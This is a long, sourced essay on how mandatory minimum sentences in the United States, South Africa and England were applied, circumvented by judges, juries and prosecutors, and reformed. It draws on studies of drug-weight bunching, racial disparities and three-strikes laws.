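The plea limits had a larger and clearer effect on the courts' workload. A-III defendants usually gained nothing by pleading guilty, so they had a strong reason to demand a trial. In New York City, trials rose from 6 percent of drug dispositions to 16 percent while the rule was in force, and to 17 percent in the first half of 1976. Trials also rose from 6 to 12 percent in other felony cases, so some of the increase in drug trials would probably have happened without the law.

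A trial took ten to fifteen times as long as a case that ended without one. If a trial took ten times as long, 100 cases with 6 trials would need as much court time as 154 cases with none (94 + 60), and 100 cases with 16 trials would need as much as 244 (84 + 160). The median drug case in the city took 173 days in 1973 and 340 days in 1976.

The new judges did not solve the problem. New York City went from 50 criminal courts in early 1972 to 117 in 1975, but they disposed of 21,900 indictments in both years. Defense lawyers filed more motions to delay mandatory sentences, and some judges said they granted postponements more readily when they did not want to imprison a defendant. The courts also began giving the new judges other work, sending about 1,000 non-drug cases to Manhattan's drug courts in 1974 while the backlog of drug cases was still growing.

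The law worked most smoothly in Erie County, which includes Buffalo, and officials there continued to bargain. By early 1976, drug offenders in the county were going to prison or jail at five times the 1973 rate, but the demand for trials had not risen. The statute fixed the charge but left a range for the minimum term, so prosecutors promised A-III defendants a short minimum in return for a guilty plea.

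Another provision of the 1973 law required prison for almost anyone convicted of a second felony. The committee reviewed 25 such convictions and found six that had not led to prison. In five of those six, the record of the earlier felony seems to have been missing from the file at sentencing, so the court did not know the rule applied and nobody had to evade it.

The committee found no lasting fall in heroin use. Dealers became more cautious for some months after September 1973, but deaths from narcotics and cases of serum hepatitis, a disease that spreads through shared needles, showed no significant change that the committee could tie to the law. These findings are little evidence of what certain imprisonment would do, because imprisonment never became certain. Erie County provides slightly better evidence, because heroin was as common there in 1976 as before despite the increase in sentences.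 But even there, people arrested for drug felonies were no more likely to be locked up than in the state as a whole.

### Massachusetts: acquittals in place of probation

In Boston, the share of defendants charged with carrying a gun who avoided conviction, including those who fled, rose from 53.5 percent in 1974 to 80 percent in 1976, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Mandatory Sentencing* (1982). Among those sentenced, the share sent to jail rose from 23 percent under the old law to 100 percent under the new one.

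Rossman, Froyd and colleagues (1979), in *The Impact of the Mandatory Gun Law in Massachusetts*, calculated that the share of all gun-carrying defendants in Boston who received a jail term rose from 11.1 percent in 1974 to 21.3 percent in 1976. The share rose even though convictions fell by more than half, because the chance of jail after conviction more than quadrupled. A mandatory term can change outcomes most where judges have rarely imposed one before. New York's courts were already imprisoning a third of the drug offenders they convicted, so imprisonment had less room to rise and offset the fall in convictions.

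Many of those who went to jail were also serving a longer sentence for another crime, and Rossman and colleagues estimated that the law changed the sentence of at most about 40 people a year in Boston. A larger group, who would have received probation or a suspended sentence before the law, received no penalty.

The new acquittals came mostly from the Superior Court, which gave a fresh trial to anyone who appealed a conviction in the lower courts. One in five convicted defendants appealed in 1974, and nearly all did by 1976. At the same time, the share of Superior Court trials ending in a guilty verdict fell from 91 percent to 35 percent. Part of this drop can be explained without any evasion of the law. When a guilty plea means certain jail, defendants who would once have settled go to trial if the prosecution's case is weak, and the prosecution loses more often. But the researchers also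 watched a jury acquit a defendant who barely disputed the facts and instead conveyed that he was not the sort of person who belonged in jail for a year.

There is less agreement about how the police responded. Of 79 officers interviewed, 70 said they had become more selective about whom they frisked, and the number of incidents in which Boston police took a gun without arresting anyone rose by 120 percent between 1974 and 1976. The National Institute of Justice treats this as a sign that discretion had moved from the courtroom to the street. However, the increase came from indoor incidents. Some were in people's homes, where it was unclear at the time whether the law applied, but others were in places it did cover. Outdoors, where most incidents happened, Rossman and colleagues found no significant change in the arrest rate, and they concluded that the police had not widely evaded the law.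 They are probably right about guns found on the street, but the arrest rate leaves out guns that officers chose not to look for.

Choosing a different charge was an easier way around the law. "Carrying" a gun brought the mandatory year, while "possession" did not, and the only difference was that carrying involved movement. Officials in Springfield admitted that they often charged possession to avoid the minimum. In Boston, police and courts filed 3.4 carrying charges for each possession charge in 1974, 7 in 1975 and 2.5 in 1976. The law seems to have been enforced most strictly in its first year, when the newspapers were watching. Beha's *And Nobody Can Get You Out* (1976) found the courts and police trying to enforce it, but covered only those twelve months and so missed the later reversal.

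### Michigan: the same sentence in two parts

Detroit is a stricter test, because the prosecutor largely kept his promise not to bargain. Loftin, Heumann and McDowall (1983), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Firearms Violence*, collected every case of certain violent felonies that the city's felony court decided from 1976 to 1978. They compared the change in sentences for crimes with a gun to the change for the same crimes without one. Anything that affected all violent crime alike, such as the court's 1977 campaign to clear its backlog, would not affect the difference between the two.

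If the law had worked as written, sentences in gun cases would have risen by about two years relative to those in other cases. When the researchers counted everyone charged, including those who went free, they found no significant change for four of the six crimes they analyzed, among them murder and armed robbery. Among people imprisoned for armed robbery, sentences in gun cases rose by 388 days relative to the others, a little over half of the extra two years.

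Judges and lawyers in Detroit said in interviews that each kind of crime had a "going rate," and that judges kept to it by taking the new two years out of the old sentence. One prosecutor gave the example of a minimum of seven and a half years, which had become five and a half, plus two for the gun. A judge agreed that a robber who would once have received five years now received three plus two. This complied with the law because each defendant received the mandatory term, but the total sentence was the same.

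This arithmetic did not work when the usual sentence was less than two years. Some robbers who would once have received a year and a day now got that plus two years, which partly explains why sentences rose at all. For minor assaults, which had usually brought probation, judges and defense lawyers turned to the waiver trial, in which the defendant waives a jury and the judge decides the case. The judge had often already indicated the outcome in chambers. The judge might then find that the prosecution had not proved the gun could fire, convict the defendant of assault only, and impose probation. Lawyers called these "wired trials." Prosecutors would object for the record, but one defense attorney said most of them knew what was going on.

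For felonious assault, the least serious crime in the study, the chance of conviction fell significantly, but those convicted became more likely to go to prison and stayed there longer. This pattern, a smaller version of the one in Boston, appeared mainly where the new term was far above what the court thought the crime deserved. The judges' earlier views about punishment were a better predictor of how they would apply the law than its wording was.

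### The older record, and what Tonry makes of it

English juries had done the same thing two centuries earlier. Stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a capital crime in the eighteenth century, and juries that did not want to hang a thief valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were worth. When Parliament raised the threshold to five pounds in 1827, juries began to value stolen goods at four pounds and nineteen shillings, which shows that they were choosing values to fall just below it. Boston's possession charges and Detroit's inoperable guns served the same purpose, and in each case the person who established the fact that triggered the penalty also disliked the penalty.

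In *Mostly Unintended Effects of Mandatory Penalties*, Michael Tonry (2009) combines this history with the American studies. He argues that two centuries of research consistently show that judges, juries and prosecutors circumvent mandatory minimums, and that these laws make decisions less open, cause injustice in many cases and produce wide disparities between similar ones. He also doubts that mandatory minimums deter crime, and concludes that legislatures informed by the research would repeal them.

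The three state studies support the claim about circumvention well, because officials in all three states found ways to soften the law, even though the laws covered different crimes and blocked different ways of avoiding them. The studies are weaker evidence that the laws made little difference to sentences. Most of the court figures for New York and Massachusetts compare one period with another, and other things changed in between, as the fall in New York's non-drug indictments shows. Only the Detroit study had a built-in comparison group for its sentencing results, and it found that people sent to prison got longer terms for four of the six crimes.

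All three studies were also short. New York's stopped after less than three years, when the courts were still working through their backlog. The National Institute of Justice later found that imprisonment for drug crimes kept rising after the study ended, to a rate of more than 2,100 people a year in the first half of 1977, compared with about 1,500 in 1973. By then the legislature had lifted the ban on A-III pleas, which was part of the law's protection against evasion. Demand for trials dropped at once, and sentencing more offenders became easier.

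Michigan's longer record is even harder to reconcile with the idea that courts simply neutralize such laws. The statute has changed little since 1976, and the Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) rejected a claim that its fixed two-year terms violated the state constitution. Safe & Just Michigan's *The Problems of Mandatory Sentencing* (2020), from a group that campaigns against the law, reports that nearly 400 people were in the state's prisons in October 2018 for a felony-firearm conviction and nothing else. More than half of all those imprisoned under the law came from Wayne County, where judges in the 1970s had worked hard to avoid it. Those judges knew what sentences had been usual before the law existed. Later judges lacked that experience and may have come to treat the two years as part of the normal sentence, which Loftin and colleagues had thought possible. The 2018 count cannot show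 how many other defendants escaped the charge, but it does show that some people were still in prison under this law alone four decades after it passed.

### New York's repeal

New York's ban on A-III plea bargains lasted less than three years, but the minimums it was meant to protect lasted, with amendments, for more than three decades. They remained in force even after losing much of their support among the officials who applied them. Twenty years after the law passed, the state's corrections commissioner, Thomas Coughlin, told legislators that it had lost any deterrent effect it might once have had, according to *NY Re-Examines Tough Drug Laws* in Prison Legal News.

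In 2004 the legislature replaced the life sentences with fixed terms and raised some of the trigger weights. In 2009 it abolished the minimums for a range of drug felonies, but kept mandatory prison terms for the most serious ones, and let judges send more defendants to treatment instead of prison. *End of An Era?*, a study of the 2009 changes in New York City, found that the rate at which courts diverted eligible defendants to treatment rose by 35 percent, although practice varied a good deal among the boroughs.

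## How prosecutors gained the discretion that judges lost

Judges, juries, police and prosecutors all helped to soften the state laws of the 1970s, but in the federal system most of the power to soften a minimum went to prosecutors. A federal minimum binds a judge only after a prosecutor has charged an offense that carries it and put forward the facts that trigger it. The judge can then sentence below the minimum only through the safety valve or at the prosecutor's request.

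### Who decides the weight

*The Consequences of Mandatory Minimum Prison Terms* (Vincent and Hofer, 1994), a report for the research center of the federal courts, describes two defendants from the same crack conspiracy. One was a 49-year-old woman with no criminal record whose sons ran the business and sold crack from her home. She did not sell drugs or make money from them, but she knew what her sons were doing. A jury found her guilty, and she faced a ten-year minimum because of the weight of crack in the whole conspiracy. The other defendant sold crack on the street for the group and was already serving a sentence for beating someone to death with a baseball bat. In his plea bargain, the government linked him to a smaller amount of crack, so his minimum was five years. He received 57 months because he cooperated.

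A laboratory can determine the weight of drugs in a bag, but in a conspiracy case someone has to decide how much of the group's drugs to attribute to each member. The prosecutor makes the first proposal, and often the only one.

The Sentencing Commission measured how often defendants avoided minimums in a 1991 report to Congress, using a national sample of 1,136 defendants from fiscal 1990. Its researchers read the case files to identify people whose conduct seemed to call for a minimum. According to Vincent and Hofer, 40 percent of those people received less than the minimum that applied. Twenty-six percent had pleaded guilty to a charge with a lower minimum or none, and courts had convicted another 16 percent of lesser counts, mostly because of plea agreements. (These add up to more than 40 percent, presumably because a lesser charge can still bring a long sentence.)

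*Mandatory Minimum Sentences*, a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, gave a similar result. In its sample, 34 percent of offenders were not convicted under the minimum that appeared to fit their conduct. Of those who were, 85 percent received at least the minimum, and the others received less because prosecutors had asked for a reduction in return for assistance. If both figures apply to the same 100 people, 34 avoid the minimum before conviction and about 10 afterward (66 × 0.15). These studies predate the safety valve, so a judge acting alone could not have gone below the minimum for any of the 10.

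Prosecutors often used this power mercifully. Some federal districts had policies meant to spare low-level offenders, and people on the edge of a drug operation were much less likely to receive the minimum than those at its center. But street dealers were more likely to receive the minimum than either the helpers below them or the suppliers above them, and more than a third of defendants with large drug amounts received less than the minimum. Vincent and Hofer attribute this partly to the rewards for cooperation, since suppliers have more information to offer.

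State prosecutors did much the same with the "three strikes" laws of the 1990s, which set long minimums for repeat offenders. The economist David Bjerk found in *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty* (2005) that prosecutors avoided the laws for some defendants by prosecuting them for lesser crimes than the ones police had arrested them for.

### Crack cases at 280 grams

All of these studies depend on someone's judgment about which minimum a defendant's conduct called for. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test when it raised the amount of crack that triggers the ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, used this change to check whether recorded drug weights changed with the threshold.

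Economists call a pile-up of cases at a threshold "bunching." Bunching is hard to interpret at most drug thresholds because they are round numbers, and recorded weights tend to cluster at 50, 100 or 500 grams regardless of the law. But there is no natural reason for weights to cluster at 280 grams, and before 2010 almost none did. Tuttle compared the share of cases between 280 and 290 grams before and after the change, a method known as difference-in-bunching. The method uses the earlier distribution of weights to estimate what the later one would have been if the threshold had not changed.

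The data cover 50,273 federal crack cases from 1999 to 2015, leaving out those of 1,000 grams or more. Adding some of Tuttle's narrower ranges together gives this picture:

| Crack weight used at sentencing | 1999–2010 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 g | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 to 28 g | 29.7% | 22.2% |
| 28 to 50 g | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| 50 to 280 g | 38.6% | 35.9% |
| 280 to 290 g | 0.5% | 3.8% |
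| 290 to 1,000 g | 9.0% | 10.3% |

The share of cases just above the new 280-gram trigger rose by 3.3 percentage points. The share between 50 and 280 grams fell by 2.7 points, enough to account for 80 percent of the rise, though the margin of error runs from about half the rise to more than all of it. The share above 290 grams did not fall. We would expect this pattern if prosecutors were raising weights to reach the trigger. The share between 28 and 50 grams, just above the new five-year trigger of 28 grams, also rose.

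A prosecutor can raise the drug weight attributed to a defendant without breaking any rule. An informant may testify about earlier sales, or the prosecutor may hold one member of a conspiracy responsible for what the others sold. Under the sentencing guidelines, courts should also estimate the quantity when the drugs police seized do not reflect the scale of the offense.

Tuttle also checked whether the bunching began before cases reached federal prosecutors. Dealers might have begun carrying different amounts, or police might have changed how they made their cases, but records of drug seizures show no bunching at 280 grams. State authorities might have sent their larger cases to federal court, but the share of large cases in Florida's own records did not change when bunching increased in the state's federal districts. The bunching first appears in federal prosecutors' case files.

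These files identify the lead prosecutor in each case. Among prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010, about 30 percent had a larger share of cases at 280 to 290 grams than the 0.4 percent normal before the change. The other 70 percent had no cases in that range. A single case was usually enough to put a prosecutor above 0.4 percent. Two statistical methods that allow for chance and for differences between cases gave estimates from 22 to 30 percent, and Tuttle summarizes the share as 20 to 30 percent.

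The same prosecutors also tended to have more cases just above other triggers, including the old one at 50 grams, and those who moved to another district continued the pattern there. After one of them arrived, colleagues in the new district began to have more cases just above a trigger too, and this continued after the newcomer left. Tuttle suggests that prosecutors may have been learning a technique or adopting a norm from each other.

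### The racial disparity

The share of cases at 280 to 290 grams rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points for white defendants. Only 544 white defendants appear in the data after 2010, so Tuttle tested whether the gap could be due to chance. In 500 simulations in which white defendants were as likely as everyone else to fall in that range, a gap that large appeared six times.

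The gap probably doesn't arise because Black and Hispanic defendants sold more crack. Before 2010, when no minimum depended on whether a weight was 100 grams or 250, weights between 60 and 280 grams were distributed almost identically across the groups. The gap also appears among defendants with similar education, ages and criminal records, although it is not statistically clear among those with the longest records.

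The evidence that similar defendants received different treatment is much stronger than the evidence about why. The gap was largest in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur, which Tuttle treats as suggestive evidence of prejudice. But a state's searches are only an indirect measure of what its federal prosecutors think, and prosecutors see facts about a case that datasets leave out.

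### Bargaining down or building up

Bjerk (2017), in *Mandatory Minimums and the Sentencing of Federal Drug Crimes*, had noticed the bunching earlier and gave the opposite explanation. In more than 63,000 cases from fiscal 2011 and 2012, Bjerk found far more defendants just above the triggers than just below them, for every major drug. Bjerk thought it very unlikely that a prosecutor could negotiate a weight up to a trigger, since a defendant has no reason to agree. Bjerk found it more plausible that the two sides were settling on a weight lower than the true one, and that the prosecutor would go no lower than the trigger.

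For crack, the evidence favors building up. Cases did not disappear from the range above 290 grams after 2010, as they should have if bargaining were the whole explanation. Tuttle also found that bunching was stronger in cases that went to trial, with a rise of 6.7 percentage points. Under the bargaining explanation it should have been weaker there, because the two sides had not reached a bargain.

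Bjerk may still be right about other drugs. The weights that trigger their mandatory minimums have not changed and are round numbers, so the comparison that works for crack can't be made for them. Prosecutors certainly lower some weights, as the street dealer's plea bargain shows. A prosecutor who can choose the weight may lower it to help one defendant and raise it to threaten another.

In Bjerk's data, only 46 percent of defendants whose recorded weight reached the ten-year trigger received a sentence at or above their minimum, and the rest served an average term of five years. The safety valve accounted for more than 70 percent of the sentences below the minimum at both triggers. Judges largely control the safety valve, so prosecutors did not gain all the discretion that judges had lost. But it was open to only 12 percent of the crack defendants who had reached a trigger, compared with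 40 to 50 percent for other drugs, mainly because crack defendants had longer criminal records.

Bjerk found that crossing the trigger made little difference to crack sentences in those two years, because courts were already giving crack defendants long terms. Tuttle reproduced this result, but found a clear jump in the longer period from 2011 to 2015. Defendants with 270 to 280 grams received an average of 9.6 years, and those with 280 to 290 grams received 11.4. Tuttle attributes the jump to sentencing guidelines that became more lenient below the trigger, which made the minimum matter more. The effect of a statutory minimum can therefore grow without any change to its text, if the sentences around it get shorter.

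### What the 2010 Act achieved anyway

The bunching affected only a small share of crack cases, and many more people no longer faced a minimum because of the Act. After 2010, crack sentences fell by about 1.3 years relative to sentences for other drugs, and by about two years for defendants with more than 50 grams, who had the most to gain. Tuttle estimates that the change spared crack defendants about 17,500 years in prison between 2011 and 2015. Most of this benefit went to Black defendants, who made up about 85 percent of the total. But among defendants with more than 50 grams, sentences fell further for white defendants than for Black and Hispanic ones, so prosecutors' response offset part of the gain.

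Congress caused only part of the fall in sentences. Bjerk (2016), in *Mandatory Minimum Policy Reform and the Sentencing of Crack Cocaine Defendants*, notes that the average crack sentence fell by 17 months from the two years before the Act to the two years after it. Most of this continued a decline that had begun around 2007, when the Supreme Court let judges reject the guidelines' harsh treatment of crack and the Sentencing Commission reduced the recommended terms. Bjerk thinks the Act mattered mainly because the old minimums would otherwise have stopped the decline. Tuttle's comparison with other drugs measures the size of the change better, but it cannot fully separate the Act's effect from that of the new crack guidelines the commission issued a few months later.

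### A higher standard of proof

Until 2013, a judge could decide the drug weight at sentencing, and the prosecutor had to show only that the weight was more likely than not correct. In *Alleyne v. United States*, decided five to four in June 2013, the Supreme Court held that any fact that raises a minimum sentence is part of the crime, so a jury must find it beyond a reasonable doubt.

Few drug defendants go to trial, but the ruling also affected plea bargains. A defense lawyer could now threaten to contest a drug weight when the evidence for it might have convinced a judge but would not convince a jury. If prosecutors had been relying on such evidence, they would have had to stop claiming some of the weights just above the trigger for the mandatory minimum.

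In the prosecutors' files, the share of crack cases with a weight of 280 to 290 grams fell by a quarter, from 9.1 percent in 2011 to 2013 to 6.8 percent in 2014 to 2016. Both figures are higher than those in the sentencing data, probably because many files record no weight. Tuttle also compared cases that prosecutors received shortly before and after the ruling with cases from the same weeks of other years. The share in this range fell abruptly, by about 15 percentage points when the comparison covered 130 days on each side. With 60 days on each side, the estimate was similar but too imprecise to rule out chance.

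Another possible explanation is that in August 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told prosecutors not to charge certain nonviolent defendants with short criminal records with the weights that trigger minimums. But more than two-thirds of the defendants in the 280-to-290-gram range had records too long to qualify. The ruling is more likely to have reduced the bunching, probably because prosecutors could not have proved some of the weights to a jury. The Court changed only what it took to prove the trigger, not the trigger or the minimum itself, and three-quarters of the bunching remained after the ruling.

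### Giving discretion back to judges

An earlier ruling returned some discretion to judges, which made it possible to see how they would use it. The Sentencing Commission's 1980s guidelines gave judges a narrow range for each sentence, based on the offense and the defendant's record, and judges had to stay within it except in unusual cases. *Trial by Legislature* (Riley, 2010) recounts the case that ended this system. A jury found that Freddie Booker had possessed 92.5 grams of crack, which, with his record, gave a range of 210 to 262 months. The judge then decided that Booker had probably possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, and sentenced him to 360 months. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that such binding guidelines were unconstitutional and made them advisory, but the statutory minimums stayed in force.

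Justice Stevens, who dissented from that remedy, predicted that the old disparities between similar defendants would return. The Sentencing Commission reported in 2010 that they had. It estimated that the gap in sentence length between Black and white men in otherwise similar cases had grown from 5.5 percent to 23.3 percent. The commission later reduced the second figure to 19.5 percent and asked Congress to make the guidelines nearly binding again.

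Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, argue that the commission measured the wrong thing. It compared each sentence with the one the guidelines recommended, but that recommendation depends on what the prosecutor charged. Suppose police arrest two men for the same conduct. The prosecutor charges one with an offense that carries a five-year minimum and the other with a lesser offense, and they receive 60 months and 30 months, as the guidelines recommend. The commission's method would find no disparity, although one sentence is twice as long as the other.

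Starr and Rehavi instead linked the records of four federal agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentence. They compared Black and white men with the same arrest offense and similar criminal records and backgrounds. In non-drug cases from 2007 to 2009, the Black men received sentences about 10 percent longer. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to charge them with an offense that carried a minimum, and this difference in charging explained between half and all of the gap. The researchers do not claim to have proved discrimination, since two men arrested for the same offense may have done different things. But charging comes before the stage that the commission had studied.

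They then looked for a change when the Court decided *Booker*. Judges immediately began departing from the guidelines much more often, so any tendency to treat Black defendants worse should have shown up quickly. The racial gap did not grow after the ruling and may have narrowed slightly, nor did it grow over the whole period from 2003 to 2009. This is good evidence against a large and sudden effect, but weaker evidence against a slow one. The ruling applied to nearly every federal crime at once, which left no unaffected cases for comparison, and lower courts had been confused about the guidelines for months beforehand.

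According to Tuttle's summary, Yang (2015) and Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012) found that racial disparities in sentences grew after judges gained discretion, but that the growth was concentrated at mandatory minimums. Bjerk reports that Fischman and Schanzenbach argued the minimums themselves may have contributed to it.

These findings conflict on whether disparity grew, but they are fairly consistent about where it arises. Judges could use their new freedom to give shorter sentences only to defendants who were not subject to a minimum. Since prosecutors charged minimums more often against Black defendants, the racial gap could have widened even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. Starr and Rehavi also found that prosecutors charged more Black defendants with minimums immediately after *Booker*, although the increase did not last. Judges may still be biased, but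 these findings give little support to the idea that taking away their discretion would make sentences more equal. In 2005 the Justice Department proposed making the guidelines binding as minimums but not as maximums, which would have given prosecutors even more influence over sentences.

### Instructions from Washington

Prosecutors have superiors, and the attorney general can tell them how to use their discretion. These instructions have reversed several times while the minimums themselves changed much less:

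| Year | Attorney general | Instruction on charging |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | John Ashcroft | Charge the most serious offense that the prosecutor can readily prove |
| 2013 | Eric Holder | Leave out the drug weights that trigger minimums for certain nonviolent defendants with short records |
| 2017 | Jeff Sessions | Return to the most serious readily provable offense |
| 2022 | Merrick Garland | Use minimums more sparingly in drug cases |
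| 2025 | Pam Bondi | Return to the most serious readily provable offense |

Each change was made by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. *Alleyne* made the lenient instructions easier to carry out, because a judge could no longer impose a mandatory minimum based on a drug weight that the prosecutor had left out of the charge.

The instructions affect sentences, but less than their wording might suggest. Research that Tuttle cites found that Holder's policy reduced sentences for eligible defendants by 6 percent and did not change racial disparities. Garland's policy is the most likely reason that a smaller share of drug cases carried a minimum in fiscal 2024 than in 2023. The share barely changed in fiscal 2025, but that is weak evidence about the effect of Bondi's policy. She issued it in February 2025, four months into the fiscal year, and prosecutors had charged many of the people sentenced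 that year under the earlier policy.

Individual prosecutors also keep considerable freedom whatever the policy. Differences between federal districts explain only about a quarter of the variation in how often prosecutors' cases involved 280 to 290 grams, so colleagues in the same office often behaved differently. Tuttle found no change in the bunching after Sessions withdrew Holder's instruction in May 2017.

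## Sentencing laws with ballot protection, expiry dates or exceptions

Congress can repeal a federal drug minimum by an ordinary vote, but ballot measures in California and Oregon made long sentences hard for legislators to shorten. South Africa's Parliament gave its minimum sentences an expiry date. South African and English statutes also let judges impose less than the minimum on grounds set out in the law.

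### California's three-strikes law

A bill to impose life sentences on third-time felons failed in a California Assembly committee in April 1993. That October, supporters began collecting signatures for a ballot measure, Proposition 184. Murders by people with earlier felony convictions had alarmed the public, and legislators revived the bill and rewrote it to match the ballot measure. The governor signed the bill in March 1994, and in November voters approved the almost identical Proposition 184.

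A "strike" is a conviction for a felony that state law lists as serious or violent, such as robbery or the burglary of a home. Under the 1994 law, someone with one strike received twice the usual term for any new felony. Someone with two received 25 years to life, however minor the new felony and however old the strikes. *Three Strikes*, a report by Brown and Jolivette (2005) for the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, gives the example of a person convicted of receiving stolen property after earlier convictions for burgling a home and assaulting a police officer. That person would typically have served two years under the old law, but would receive 25 years to life under the 1994 law.

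In California, statutes passed by voters are harder to change than those passed by the legislature, as the appeals judge Hoffstadt explains in *It's a bird, it's a plane… It's a super statute* (2023). To amend the three-strikes law, the legislature needs two-thirds of each house, or a majority vote followed by the voters' approval. Even the California Legislature's *AB 50* (2004), which would have changed "a" to "any" in one definition, required two-thirds. The same section of the penal code contains an older rule that adds five years for repeat serious felonies. A simple majority can lengthen that five-year term but not shorten it.

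The California Legislature's *SB 79* (1998) would have reserved the life sentence for people whose new felony was itself serious or violent. It too needed a two-thirds vote, and the legislature never made the change.

### The ruling in *Romero*

The 1994 law was meant to block evasion as well as repeal. Prosecutors had to charge every earlier strike they knew of and could not bargain strikes away. But they could ask a judge to disregard a strike "in the furtherance of justice," an exception that came from the ballot measure. The original bill had allowed such requests only for lack of evidence.

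Jesus Romero was caught in San Diego in May 1994 with 0.13 grams of crack. Two earlier convictions, for burglary and attempted burglary of homes, exposed him to a life sentence. Without them he would have faced one to six years. The judge disregarded both strikes over the prosecutor's objection and sentenced him to six years.

Werdegar (1996), in *People v. Superior Court (Romero)*, held for the California Supreme Court that judges had this power. The exception for prosecutors referred to an older statute that let judges dismiss charges on their own initiative, and the new law did not clearly take that power away. The prosecution pointed out that supporters of the ballot measure had campaigned against "soft-on-crime judges." Werdegar accepted that they had wanted to restrict judges, but recognized only the restrictions stated in the text. Werdegar also doubted that the state constitution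 would allow a prosecutor to veto a judge's decision to dismiss.

Under the court's ruling, a judge who disregards a strike must record the reasons, and a higher court can review them. Dislike of the law is not a sufficient reason. Romero's judge had not recorded adequate reasons, so the court set the sentence aside and sent the case back.

The National Institute of Justice reported that legislative leaders immediately announced plans to reverse the ruling. But rewriting the three-strikes law would have required a two-thirds vote in each house or another public vote. This requirement, designed to keep the law strict, may therefore have helped to preserve the judges' power to soften it.

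Brown and Jolivette cite surveys of district attorneys suggesting that courts disregarded strikes in 25 to 45 percent of third-strike cases. Prosecutors also applied the law differently from county to county. Kern County had 1,518 people in prison under the law for every 100,000 felony arrests and San Francisco had 113, though differences in local crime may explain part of the gap. In 1994, analysts predicted that the law would add more than 100,000 prisoners by 2003. At the end of 2004, 42,810 people were in prison under it, many of whom would have been in prison anyway.

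### What the voters changed

In November 2004, Proposition 66 would have narrowed California's three-strikes law, but only 47 percent of voters supported it. Proposition 36 passed in 2012 with 69.3 percent of the vote, according to the ballot record *Three Strikes Law. Repeat Felony Offenders. Penalties* (2012). It generally limited the life sentence to people whose third felony was serious or violent. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Three Strikes Law. Repeat Felony Offenders. Penalties. Initiative Statute*, supporters said that it restored the law's original intent. Opponents warned that it would release dangerous criminals.

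The 2012 measure also let people already serving life for a lesser third felony ask for a shorter term. A court could refuse only if release would pose an unreasonable danger to the public. Skog and Lacoe (2025), in *Three Strikes Resentencing under Proposition 36 (2012)*, counted 2,217 people who left prison early as a result. Within three years, 25 percent of them had a new conviction, compared with 42 percent of everyone released from the state's prisons in fiscal 2018–19. This gap does not measure the effect of resentencing, because the people resentenced were much older (two-thirds were at least 50) and new convictions become rarer with age. About 2 percent of those resentenced were convicted of a new serious or violent felony, which is a more useful figure for judging the opponents' warning.

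Voters left the doubled sentence for a second strike in place. The California Policy Lab's *Report Provides In-Depth Look at Three-Strikes Law in California* found that the law had lengthened the sentences of more than a third of the people in the state's prisons in January 2022. The share was 26 percent in 2004, but the prison population shrank a great deal between those years, so the number of people affected probably fell.

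In 2024 voters approved a different Proposition 36, which increased penalties for some theft and drug crimes. It reversed parts of Proposition 47, which had reduced such penalties in 2014 (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Allows Felony Charges and Increases Sentences for Certain Drug and Theft Crimes*). The 2024 measure did not rewrite the three-strikes law, but it can make the law apply in more cases. A third shoplifting offense can now be a felony, and anyone with a strike receives a doubled term for a new felony.

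California's life sentence for any third felony lasted 18 years. New York's drug minimums, which an ordinary majority could have repealed at any time, lasted more than three decades. Ballot protection probably delayed reform in California after 1998, but a harsh sentencing law can last a long time without it.

### Oregon's Measure 11

Oregon's voters approved Measure 11 in November 1994. It set minimum sentences for a list of violent and sexual crimes, from five years and ten months for second-degree robbery to 25 years for murder, and it applied to defendants as young as 15. Another measure on the same ballot required a two-thirds vote in each house to shorten any sentence that voters had approved. In 1997 the legislature reached two-thirds in both houses and let judges go below the minimum in some of the less serious cases. In 2000 voters rejected a full repeal by almost three to one.

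In *Oregon's Measure 11 Sentencing Reform* (2004), a RAND Corporation evaluation, Merritt, Fain and Turner found that after the law took effect, prosecutors brought fewer charges for the crimes it covered and more for related crimes it did not cover, such as lower degrees of robbery or assault. People convicted of the covered crimes went to prison for longer. Because the study compares the periods before and after the law, falling crime could explain some of the drop in covered charges, but not the rise in lesser charges. The two-thirds rule made it hard for legislators to shorten the sentences, but prosecutors could still decide case by case whether the minimums applied.

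### South Africa's expiry date

South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, when public fear of crime was high. Two years later Parliament passed temporary minimum sentences, including life imprisonment for planned murder and some rapes, and 15 years for a first robbery with aggravating circumstances. They took effect in May 1998 and were due to expire after two years under a sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed. The president could postpone the expiry with Parliament's agreement.

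The government postponed it repeatedly. In 2007 Parliament removed the sunset clause and made the minimums permanent, and they remain in force.

A sunset clause is meant to shift the burden of assembling a majority from those who want to repeal a law to those who want to keep it, because the law lapses if nobody acts. South Africa's clause ensured that Parliament would return to the question of mandatory minimums, but the burden was small. Renewal took only a short proclamation and a vote, and nobody had to show that the minimums had reduced crime. Any politician who let them lapse would also have had to answer for the next notorious murder.

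### How courts read an exception

The South African law let a judge impose less than the minimum if there were "substantial and compelling circumstances," but did not define the phrase. Some judges at first took it to mean that a case had to be exceptional. In *S v Malgas* (2001), the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected that reading. It told judges to treat the minimum as the ordinary sentence and not to depart from it for flimsy reasons. But they could weigh everything that had traditionally mattered in sentencing, and should impose a lighter sentence if the minimum would be so disproportionate as to be unjust.

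The Constitutional Court endorsed this approach the same year in *S v Dodo*, when it upheld the minimum sentence for murder. The wide exception helped the law survive, because a life sentence that judges could never reduce would have been much harder to defend as constitutional.

English judges widened an exception in the Crime (Sentences) Act 1997, which required life imprisonment for a second serious violent or sexual offense unless there were "exceptional circumstances." Courts first read "exceptional" to mean unusual, so a second offender who posed little danger could still receive life. In *R v Offen* (2000), which included the case of a man who had robbed a building society with a toy gun, the Court of Appeal reasoned that Parliament had wanted to protect the public, so an offender who posed no significant risk was an exception. The Human Rights Act, which had come into force a month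 earlier, gave the court a further reason to avoid arbitrary life sentences.

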